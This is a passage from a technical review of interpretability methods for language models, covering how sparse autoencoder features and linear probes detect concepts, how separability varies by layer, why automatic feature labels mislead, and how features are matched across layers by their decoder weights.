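$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.058$$

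The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about four standard deviations above the mean. The best of the useless features would therefore score about 0.73 at first, but only about 0.5 on new texts. With 500 texts of each kind, its initial score would be about 0.57. Real features have many ties and overlap with one another, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

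Testing on new texts removes this kind of luck, but it can't show that the SAE has learned the concept. A dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions will include some that correlate with French on new texts too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some versions they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest, and in others they did the same with the encoder directions. They chose the single best feature for each concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. In one comparison, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the chosen feature was 70% accurate with the fully trained SAE, 70% with a random decoder and 65% with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs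 rather than of SAEs themselves. For a trace, a moderate score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has a unit for the concept.

### A probe or a feature

The main alternative to a single feature is a probe on the whole activation vector, usually logistic regression. It learns one weight for each dimension and uses the weighted sum to predict the label. The probe has an advantage over SAE features because its weights are fit to labels for the concept, while an SAE is trained without labels.

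When labels are available, an ordinary probe usually detects a concept better than SAE features do. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B with 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set plus probes on the top SAE features. Adding the SAE probes made the average result on test data slightly worse. It also didn't help on average when there were few training texts or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some labels were deliberately wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

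An earlier result in favour of SAEs seems to have depended partly on which tokens each kind of probe could use. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes in 2.2% of cases. This rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the maximum over all tokens while the ordinary probes still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to.

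The same gap appears in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations built from known components. Its probes detected the components with an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares probes with the best single feature in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The probes had F1 scores of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best single features had 0.73 and 0.51. But a probe on all the SAE features together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the main part of the model, so most of the information was still in the SAE, spread over many features.

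Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but dispute their implications. They argue that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, so it should be expected to do worse at detecting a concept chosen in advance. SAEs do better when the goal is to discover concepts. In one study they describe, researchers used SAE features to look for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature does less harm here because researchers can discard it once it has suggested a concept and label the headlines directly.

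Some evidence suggests that SAEs also help when researchers have a target in mind but no labelled examples of it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detecting unsafe text using only examples of safe text. Using SAE features instead of raw activations raised one method's mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that SAEs give no control over which concepts they find and need compute-intensive training for every new model, while a labelled dataset works with any model.

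Someone tracing French already knows the concept, so by Peng and colleagues' distinction the negative results apply. The probe is better for deciding whether a layer represents French at all, but the trace also needs features, because the probe doesn't split the activation into units that can be matched with units at the next layer. The two are most useful together. If the probe does well and the best single feature does poorly, the next thing to try is a probe on the top 16 or 128 features. A large improvement suggests that the dictionary has divided the concept among several features. If there is little improvement, the dictionary may be missing most of the concept.

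### Why a label is not a test

Searching Neuronpedia for "French" at every layer would be much quicker than scoring features, but Ronge and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They took the smaller Llama Scope SAEs for the residual stream at every layer and compared the automatic labels of selected features with what activated them. Some labels matched well. For example, feature 9,463 at layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences increasingly related to coffee.

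Other labels were wrong in ways that a contrast set would catch. Feature 30,028 at layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". A feature labelled as about Morocco is active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as about climate change, is active on about 97% of all tokens.

Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, so the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how strongly every feature responded to each group. Only the feature for cafés and coffee culture responded most strongly to its own group. The one for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Tracing the concept by matching labels across layers would have linked three features, at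 layers 6, 19 and 29, that are all labelled "references to coffee" but have different activation patterns on the same text and change the model's output in different ways when amplified.

Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, so those cases can't show how often labels fail. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure by having a language model write texts from each label and checking whether the feature becomes active. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21% and 28% at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and labels written by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39% and 49%. One feature that responds to the programming language Dart had a label about web development, and its activation was 0 on a text about an HTML template.

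Standard scores for feature labels are unreliable. There is no ground truth for what a feature means, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that different measures can disagree about the same label. In the common test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model tries to tell 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random texts that don't. A label like "references to coffee" could pass easily, because random texts rarely mention coffins. A misleading label can also hide a good feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected a connection with Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled as names of researchers and scientific authors.

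### Controls that make a score credible

Shuffling the labels tests whether a method can score well even when the labels have nothing to do with the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues retrained their probes with random labels, and separately with random input tokens, and accuracy on the original test texts fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. They also compressed the activations so that the probe had fewer weights to learn. With 40 weights instead of 4,096, the ambition probes at three layers of Llama-3-8B were still at least 75% accurate, which makes it less likely that the probes were learning the concept themselves instead of reading it from the activations. Applying the shuffled-label test to a feature search requires repeating the whole search with shuffled labels. If the best feature for random labels scores 0.72 on the texts used to choose it, then a score of 0.75 for the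 real labels is weak evidence that the chosen feature detects the concept.

However, shuffling the labels can't expose a flawed contrast set. If only the texts with the concept end in a full stop, shuffling breaks that link too, so the score falls to chance just as it would for a clean set.

Random features show how much of a score comes from having a large dictionary. "Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders" includes two baselines: 20 randomly chosen active features, and the single direction in which the activations vary most. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studies the prediction of clinical trial results, compares an SAE with an untrained random dictionary of the same size. The SAE had features that detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, against 19 for the random dictionary and 5 for the model's own neurons. Training had a much clearer benefit here than in Korznikov and colleagues'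 experiments, perhaps because their partly random SAEs could still learn everything that wasn't fixed.

Testing on unseen topics is the hardest control and the best one for finding shortcuts. We hold back whole subjects, sources or styles instead of random texts, so that a feature for French cooking can't pass as a feature for French. Probes need this control as much as features do. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the boundary between texts with and without a concept may not be linear, and a linear probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

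Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on eight datasets with altered test texts and found that they often performed worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Feature 122,774 had an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences, but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

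## At which depth concepts become separable

A concept may be easy to detect at some layers and hard at others. To find out which, researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer's activations, using the same contrast set throughout, and plot the scores against depth. This curve doesn't depend on an SAE, so it helps distinguish a layer that lacks the concept from an SAE dictionary that lacks a feature for it. Studies place the best or earliest layer near the bottom of the model, in the middle, at the top, or in several places. Some of this disagreement reflects differences between concepts, but much of it comes from the studies' different choices of texts, labels, tokens and scores.

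### Early, middle and late

Some concepts are separable from the start. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, studied programming concepts such as loops and import statements in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model for writing code. The study compared prompts where a concept's keyword did its normal job with prompts where the same keyword was in a string, a comment or a variable name. Across 24 concepts, logistic regression probes told the two sets apart with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at every layer, so there is no particular layer at which the concepts appear.

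In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) studied a more abstract concept, the kind of thinking a question requires. Bloom's taxonomy, from education research, sorts questions into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Using 1,128 labelled questions, they trained probes to predict the level, where guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The first layer with at least 90% accuracy was layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in Gemma 3 4B. Unsurprisingly, it was also layer 4 in a DeepSeek model derived from Llama. All four models have more than 30 layers, and accuracy stayed high through the remaining ones.

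Other results point to the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the idea that models represent concepts as directions. For sentiment and toxicity, probing and steering (adding a concept's direction to the activations to change the output) both work best in the middle layers and get worse in later ones. For times and places, probe performance levels off about halfway through the model. A 2025 comparison by Agarwal and colleagues across six behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, found that both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The mathematical arguments for why models should use linear directions apply only to the last layer, so Lee and colleagues list the better results at intermediate layers as an open problem.

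Emotions may also take shape fairly early. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, summarises a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotions by averaging the residual stream over stories about it and subtracting the average across all emotions. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and this arrangement was stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. This is evidence about how the emotions relate to one another, but it doesn't establish how well a probe could detect each emotion at each layer.

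The probe scores of two concepts can also rise most sharply at different depths of the same model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) identifies the layer at which each concept's score rises most in a single step. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the score for truthfulness rose most at layer 14 and the score for toxicity at layer 22. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the corresponding layers were 1 and 14. The rise for toxicity came later in both models, but the rise for truthfulness came midway through Gemma and near the start of Llama.

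The best evidence for the last layers comes from topics. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran abstracts of scientific papers from six fields through 11 models. At each layer, they fitted a linear boundary between every pair of fields, 15 pairs in all, and averaged the accuracy. These are the best layers for seven of the models, counting from 1:

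| Model | Layers | Most separable | Average accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 40 | 38, 39 and 40 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 40 | 99.84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 25 | 99.70% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 28 | 28 | 99.85% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 47 | 98.70% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 12 | 96.68% |

The separability curves for the Gemma and Mistral models zigzag as they rise. Saglam and colleagues suggest that Gemma's zigzag comes from its attention blocks, which alternate between attending to a window of nearby tokens and attending to the whole text. Topics were more separable after the layers that attend to the whole text. A dip between neighbouring layers can therefore reflect the model's architecture rather than the concept.

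Wilam cites Tang and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons specific to one natural language are concentrated in the bottom and top layers. This fits a model that recognises French words in its bottom layers and has to choose French words in its top layers. A probe for French could still work in the middle layers, because it can combine many neurons that are not specific to French.

### Why the curves disagree

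Single words can reveal a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy. Questions at the lowest level often ask the student to define or list something, while those at the highest level ask for a design. Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore trained two classifiers on the question text alone. One used weighted word counts and was 73% accurate, and the other used sentence embeddings and was 62% accurate. Their 90% threshold marks the layer at which a probe is 17 points more accurate than the word-count classifier. The questions also came from two sources, student queries and multiple-choice exercises, so the format may reveal the level if some levels are more common in one source.

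The flat curve for code may have a similar cause. A nearby quotation mark or comment sign often shows that a keyword isn't functioning as code, and the first attention block can already pass this information to other tokens. Even toxicity, whose score rises most steeply at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, depends heavily on specific words. Palit and colleagues used a dictionary that links features across layers and found that two features at layer 0 carried most of the toxicity signal. One activates on insults about a person's mental capacity, the other on expletives and slurs.

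Separating topics depends less on a few telltale words. Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest words in the abstracts and tested separability again on the final layers of Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but the other pairs of topics remained highly separable up to 50% or 60%. The researchers didn't repeat the masking test at earlier layers, which may rely more on technical terms.

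In another test, they gave chat models the same exam questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed by only about 15 tokens, but they became linearly separable more sharply than the topics did. A contrast set for "reasoning" that differs in this way would produce a clear separability curve, but the curve would measure the presence of the instruction.

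A classifier that uses only the text, such as one based on word counts, gives a baseline for the probe's scores at every layer. If a probe scores no better than this baseline, the model need not have computed anything to make the concept separable. The more informative depth is where the probe's score rises clearly above the baseline.

The choice of labels can matter even more than the texts. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and researchers used linear probes to test whether it keeps track of the board. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers. The two labellings contain the same information once you know whose turn it is. But a linear probe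 can't convert "mine" into "black", because "mine" means black on one player's turns and white on the other's. A low curve may therefore mean that the layer represents the information in a different form from the labels.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset. The same is true of a claim about the depth at which a concept becomes separable.

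The choice of token also changes the curve, as Abdelwahab and colleagues showed with their ambition probes. Raimondi and Gabbrielli, Saglam and colleagues, and Henry all read the last token, so a concept that is obvious from the words can seem to emerge late in their curves. The relevant token isn't always the last one. Henry cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode whether a request is harmful at the last token of the instruction, but encode refusal at the last token of the template text that follows it.

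Accuracy has a ceiling, and once a curve is close to it, the "best" layer can depend on fractions of a percentage point, as with several models in the table above. Saglam and colleagues also tested whether a boundary exists that perfectly separates the texts it was fitted to. For the larger fields, with 20,000 abstracts each, finding one is informative because randomly assigned labels would almost certainly not be separable, even in the largest model's 5,120 dimensions. But a boundary that fits these texts perfectly may still make mistakes on new ones. Fitting also gets easier with more dimensions, which may partly explain why larger models did better.

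Unlike accuracy, the distance between two average activations has no upper limit, and it can grow without the concepts becoming easier to separate. If every vector doubles in length, the distance doubles too, but a probe's accuracy doesn't change. Balagansky and colleagues found that residual stream vectors get longer with depth in Gemma 2. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the distance between the average activations of neighbouring Bloom levels kept growing long after accuracy had levelled off. They interpret this as further separation, but longer vectors could also explain the growth.

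Palit and colleagues' choice of layers has a similar weakness. Their score is the dot product of the activation with the probe's direction, averaged over texts with the concept, so it depends on the activations' length as well as their alignment with that direction. At the chosen layers, the average toxicity score was 102.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.43 in Llama 3.2 1B. The layer where the score rises most steeply also isn't the one with the highest accuracy, and a concept can be easy to detect well before that layer.

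Wilam provides the clearest demonstration that the layer at which a model seems to handle a concept depends on the score, because it applies several measures to the same model and the same programming concepts. Besides training probes, Wilam found the MLP neurons that were active on every prompt for a concept and computed what share of them were not also active on every prompt that merely contained the keyword. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share peaked at around layers 17 to 19. For six Python keywords, the total number of neurons active on every prompt spiked at layers 2 and 3. The probes were nearly perfect at every layer.

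The depth also varied by model. In DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, the share of concept-specific neurons peaked at layers 6 and 7 for both Python and Rust, about 12 layers earlier than in Qwen. The ranking of concepts by share was still broadly similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Layer numbers therefore don't carry over from one model to another, though a list of concepts worth tracing may.

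### Concepts with several peaks

Looking for the best layer assumes that there is only one. Henry dropped this assumption and followed seven concepts through 35 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the contrasting texts, 250 pairs per concept. At each layer *l*, Henry took the residual stream vector of the last token and computed the separation

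$$S(l) = \frac{\left\lVert \bar{h}_A^{(l)} - \bar{h}_B^{(l)} \right\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the average vectors of the two groups of texts, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the variance within a group, summed over all dimensions. The numerator measures how far apart the groups are. Doubling every vector leaves *S* unchanged, so *S* avoids the problem with raw distances, and it requires no training.

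*S* is still only a proxy for separability, because its denominator counts the spread in every direction, including those that don't help tell the groups apart. Suppose that at two layers the averages are 2 apart and the total variance within each group is 16, so that *S* = 2/4 = 0.5 at both. Suppose also that the values are normally distributed and that only the direction along the line between the two averages carries information. If the standard deviation along that line is 0.5 at one layer, the best linear probe there has an AUROC of about 0.998. If it is 2 at the other layer, the AUROC is only 0.76. Henry acknowledges this limitation and notes that a few dimensions dominate the variance in real residual streams.

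*S* also does not fall to zero when the labels are meaningless, because the averages of two random groups of 250 texts differ by chance. This difference alone gives an *S* of about $\sqrt{2/250} \approx 0.09$.

Henry finds the peaks of the curve and cuts it at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each resulting stretch of layers is a Concept Allocation Zone, and together they cover the whole model. The method counts a peak if it stands out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, but it merges two regions if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of that maximum. Each region then receives a score:

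$$\text{score} = \frac{p}{\bar{S}}\left(1 + \frac{C}{\bar{C}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{w}{N}}$$

Here *p* is the peak's prominence, its height above the higher of the two low points next to it. *C* is the share of variance at the peak's layer that lies along the most variable direction, and bars mark averages over layers. The region covers *w* of the model's *N* layers. Tall, wide peaks score highest, and regions scoring below 0.05 count as "gentle".

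On average, a concept had 2.20 regions per model. Every concept has at least one region by construction, so this is a little more than one extra peak each, and some of those peaks are slight. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order had a peak at layer 4 and a higher-scoring one at layer 12. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, credibility had a small peak at layer 9 and its main one at layer 45, while causation had a single region that spanned the entire model. The count also depends on the minimum prominence setting. Raising it from 0.5% to 10% reduced the total for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL from 10 regions to 7.

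For a trace, it matters most whether the model uses the same direction at each peak. Henry compared the directions between the group averages at the shallow and deep peaks for 34 combinations of concept and model. The average cosine was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. This is well above the 0.02 or so expected of random directions, but well below the cutoff of 0.7 commonly used to match features. The data are consistent with either two distinct representations or one that rotates gradually. In both cases, someone who compares decoder directions at the two peaks is likely to miss the connection and needs to follow the layers in between.

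Henry also tested the regions by removing the direction between the group averages at a given layer and measuring how much the separation fell. For temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, it fell by 46.5% at the shallow peak and 77.5% at the deep one. In a companion study of 28 models, removing the direction reduced the separation by at least 20 percentage points at 98% of the gentle regions, but at only 28% of layers more than three away from any peak. The gap between these two shares depends heavily on the threshold. The first is about 1.7 times the second for a drop of at least 5 points, and about 20 times for a drop of at least 50.

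These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the test is partly circular. *S* measures the difference between the group averages, and the ablation removes that difference, so *S* must drop at the ablated layer. Only the drop that persists to the final layer is informative. The peaks are also, by definition, layers with high separation, so their separation has further to fall. A pilot experiment avoided this problem by measuring the model's next-token predictions instead. Ablating at a peak did not have a significantly larger effect on them than ablating at a matched control layer.

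Version 2 of the paper, from August 2026, retracts or weakens several results of the first version, from May:

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average regions per concept and model | 3.4 | 2.20 |
| Concepts peak in the same order in different models (median rank correlation) | 0.473, positive in all 26 models | 0.05, positive in 17 of 29 models |
| Peaks at similar depths in different models have matching directions | Supported | Left to later work |
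| The direction changes abruptly between regions | Described as a phase transition | Withdrawn |
| Main peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL | Layer 29 | Layer 45 |
| Original predictions that held up | One fully and one partly, out of seven | None |

Credibility's peak changed with the dataset even though the model stayed the same, which is worrying for anyone who wants to trace a concept. The retracted ordering also depends on how the main region is chosen. Choosing the region with the tallest peak instead of the one with the highest score raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.43. The companion study of 17 concepts found a correlation of 0.404.

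Version 2 still has several problems. When Henry replaced the texts with a set written by 14 different models, the peaks moved by a median of about 9 percentage points of model depth. People who checked the newer texts also found that none of the ten pairs they rated for moral valence was clean, because the pairs contrasted good with bad instead of moral content with its absence. The curve for this concept therefore measures something else. Since the peaks are unstable, it is worth computing a layer curve on one's own contrast set, preferably more than once with different texts, before relying on a peak's position.

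### Probes and SAE features in an Othello model

The curves so far came from probes, averages or neurons, and SAE features can give a different picture of the same model. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared SAE features with linear probes in an 8-layer version of OthelloGPT that they trained on randomly generated legal games. The probes classified each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, and their accuracy increased with depth in both training seeds.

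For the SAEs, Du and colleagues used 10 random seeds, selected the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 in each, and counted which squares the features detected. At layer 1, these were mostly corner and edge squares. At layers 2 and 4, many features detected central squares, whose pieces change colour often during a game. They conclude that SAEs reveal more distinct structure than probes, whose maps looked more scattered. But the probe maps count MLP neurons whose weights point in roughly the same direction as the probe, so some of the contrast may be between neurons and SAE features rather than between probes and SAEs.

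They also looked for features that detect stable pieces, which no later move can flip, such as a piece in a corner or an edge piece next to a stable one. Across 104,000 board positions, features with an AUROC above 0.8 for stability were most common at layers 2 to 4 and rare at layer 1 and from layer 5 onwards. The probe curve for piece ownership, by contrast, kept rising.

The two curves are for different concepts, so a probe for stability at each layer would be needed to tell whether the model stops representing stability after layer 4. The later SAEs may have split the concept among several weaker features or missed it. The features also varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that some may respond to particular edge or corner patterns rather than to stability itself. If a stability probe still did well at layer 6, a trace should continue there with groups of features.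 If the probe failed too, there would be better reason to end the trace.

### Reading a rise, a plateau and a fall

A rise in the curve means a linear classifier can detect the concept more easily from the later layer. This often happens because the model has combined information from several words, but attention can also cause it by copying an obvious fact to the probed token. Running the probe on several token positions helps distinguish the two causes.

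Goldberg and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which the model amplifies a signal that is already there. They analysed an idealised attention head that looks for a concept's direction and writes back along the same direction. For two tokens with different concept scores, the gap Δ between them grows from one layer to the next:

$$\Delta^{(l+1)} = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta^{(l)}$$

The constant λ sets how strongly the head writes the direction, γ sets how strongly its attention depends on that direction, and *V* depends on how much the scores vary among the tokens it attends to. If λγ*V* were 0.1 at every layer, the gap would be about 2.6 times as large after ten layers. Eventually attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, so the high-scoring tokens all receive nearly the same update and the relative differences between them shrink.

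In the image data, the share of patches that clearly stood out for a concept grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers. The theory gives a plausible reason for the growth, but it treats all contributions from the other heads and the MLP blocks as limited noise.

A plateau in probe accuracy means that the concept stays about equally easy to read. The direction that represents it may still change, because a separate probe is fitted to each layer and can adjust to the new direction. A trace needs to check for this separately, by applying one layer's probe to the next layer's activations or by comparing the two probes' directions. A plateau at 99% can also hide changes in how easy the concept is to read, because accuracy has little room to rise. Harder texts, such as short French sentences without accents, can reveal these changes.

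A late fall in *S* means that the concept has become harder to read linearly, but the model may not have discarded it. Other updates can add variation, which lowers *S* even if the gap between the two groups stays the same. The model may also have turned the concept into a prediction about specific next tokens, or stored it in a form that no single direction captures. Lee and colleagues note that the non-linear representations in their survey come most often from the last layer. A nonlinear classifier can check for a non-linear form, provided it passes the same controls as the linear one.

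A high or low point in a probe's scores across layers does not show whether the model uses the concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation forms from whether later layers use it, and probes test only the first. In Wilam's experiments, ablating the neurons specific to a concept had no measurable effect when there were fewer than about 20 of them, yet probes for those concepts still scored above 97%.

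## Matching features by their weights

Scoring features on a contrast set finds good candidates at each layer, but it doesn't link a feature at layer 10 to its counterpart at layer 11. The way to link them that takes the least compute uses only the weights of the two SAEs. Decoder directions are fixed vectors, and SAEs on the residual stream of the same model all have them in the same space. A single matrix multiplication can therefore compare all 16,384 directions at one layer with all 16,384 at the next, without running the language model on any text. Two published methods work this way. SAE Match gives every feature exactly one partner, while feature flow picks the closest direction and lets several features share it.

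### One-to-one pairing as an assignment problem

Balagansky and colleagues designed SAE Match to undo relabelling. Let $d_i^A$ be the decoder direction of feature *i* at layer A, and let π be a pairing that gives each feature *i* at layer A a different feature π(*i*) at layer B. The method looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \left\lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \right\rVert^2$$

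Expanding the square gives the two squared lengths minus twice the dot product. Every feature belongs to exactly one pair, so the squared lengths add up to the same number for every pairing, and only the dot products matter:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B$$

If all the directions have length 1, this sum is the total cosine similarity.

The number of one-to-one pairings is the factorial of the dictionary size, so trying them all is impossible. Assignment solvers such as the Hungarian algorithm avoid this search. In outline, each feature at layer B starts with a penalty of zero, and the solver pairs each feature at layer A with the one for which similarity minus penalty is highest. If two features at A have the same best partner, the solver raises that partner's penalty until one of them has a better option. It stops when all the partners are different. This pairing has the highest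 possible total similarity because each feature at A has the partner with the highest similarity minus penalty, and the penalties add up to the same total for every one-to-one pairing.

Suppose feature 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to feature *a* and 0.8 to feature *b*, while feature 2 has a similarity of 0.8 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. Both are most similar to *a*. If we subtract a penalty of 0.3 from each similarity to *a*, feature 1 matches better with *b* (0.8 against 0.6), and feature 2 still matches better with *a* (0.5 against 0.2). This pairing has a total similarity of 1.6 before the penalty, compared with 1.1 for the other pairing, but it doesn't match feature 1 with its most similar feature.

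The same procedure can use encoder weights, or encoder and decoder weights together, as Balagansky and colleagues did. Between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, they found that decoder weights alone did as well as both sets, while encoder weights alone did badly. One likely reason is that an encoder row must avoid responding to other features that overlap with its own, so it depends on the rest of the dictionary as well as on what the feature represents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that encoder and decoder weights give the same pairing for two SAEs on the same layer if training data is unlimited and the best dictionary is unique up to order. Two layers have different best dictionaries, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

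### Folding the thresholds into the weights

A decoder direction of length 1 contains no information about how strong the feature usually is. JumpReLU SAEs do have such information in their thresholds, which rise with depth in Gemma 2 as the residual stream vectors get longer. Parameter folding moves the thresholds into the other weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = \operatorname{diag}(1/\theta)\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}}/\theta, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\operatorname{diag}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = 1$$

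Each raw score is now smaller by a factor of $\theta_i$ and has to exceed 1 instead of $\theta_i$, so the same features are active. The decoder column is longer by the same factor, so the reconstruction doesn't change either. But the decoder columns now have different lengths, and the squared distance between two of them becomes

$$\theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\,\theta_j\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Folding helps most when activations have to pass from one SAE to the other. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 10, its match at the next layer has a threshold of 15, and the vectors at that layer are 1.5 times as long. An activation of 20 at the earlier layer should become 30 at the later one, but copying it directly gives 20. With folded weights, the activation is 20/10 = 2, and the later decoder multiplies it by 15 to give 30.

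Folding can also change which features are matched. Suppose one layer has a strong feature with a threshold of 10 and a weak one with a threshold of 2, and the next layer has a strong feature with a threshold of 15 and a weak one with a threshold of 3. The cosine is 0.6 between the two strong features, 0.5 between the two weak ones, and 0.7 for each mixed pair. Without folding, the mixed pairs have the higher total cosine, 1.4 against 1.1. Folding multiplies each cosine by the product of the two thresholds, so pairing strong with strong and weak with weak scores 10 × 15 × 0.6 + 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 93, and the mixed pairs score 42.

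The growth from layer to layer does not contribute to this reversal. If the thresholds at the later layer were 10 and 2 instead of 15 and 3, both totals would shrink by a third and the pairing would stay the same. When we match decoder weights, folding therefore affects the pairing only through differences in threshold within a layer.

Balagansky and colleagues report that folding lowered the matching error, but they measured it on folded weights, which is the quantity folded matching minimises. Their better evidence is that a language model judged the folded matches more similar in meaning, and that matched features were active together more often. Laptev and colleagues later tested layers 14 and 15 and found that folding barely changed which features were paired, except when the comparison included the encoder offsets. Folding did help when they used the pairing to carry activations from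 one layer to the next, as the example above suggests.

### Chaining pairings across layers

Matching neighbouring layers also gives an approximate match between distant ones. If feature 5 at layer 10 pairs with feature 9 at layer 11, and feature 9 pairs with feature 2 at layer 12, then feature 5 at layer 10 corresponds to feature 2 at layer 12. In terms of permutation matrices,

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\,P^{(A \to B)}$$

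Instead of chaining matches, one can match A and C directly. Chaining works better when features drift, but after one wrong link, the rest of the chain follows the wrong feature. If 90% of the links are right at each step and errors never correct themselves, only 59% of chains are still right after five steps.

Balagansky and colleagues compared chains with direct matching on Gemma 2 2B, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. Chains did well over short distances, especially in the later layers, but did worse than direct matching over longer distances.

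### How good the matches are

To judge the matches, the researchers gave pairs of Neuronpedia labels to GPT-4o mini and asked whether they meant the same thing, might mean the same thing, or were different. They collected about 1,600 judgements on 100 chains, each spanning 16 layers. The share of pairs judged the same was almost zero in the early layers and began to rise only after layer 10. From the three starting layers, similarity fell gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers.

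These judgements depend on the labels, which are often wrong. A wrong label can hide a good match, and two vague labels can make poorly matched features look similar. The probability that matched features are active together, which doesn't depend on labels, also rose after layer 10. But it was above zero in the early layers too, so some of those matches may be better than their labels suggest.

A feature in a larger model also appears to last for a few layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B that has close cosine matches in the adjacent layers, and estimates that its pattern mainly forms and works in layers 26 to 29. Adding the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at earlier layers changed the output about as strongly as adding it at layer 28.

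Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the residual stream at layer *t*, reordered the activations according to the pairing, and decoded them with the SAE from layer *t* + 1:

$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}\,P^{(t \to t+1)} f^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

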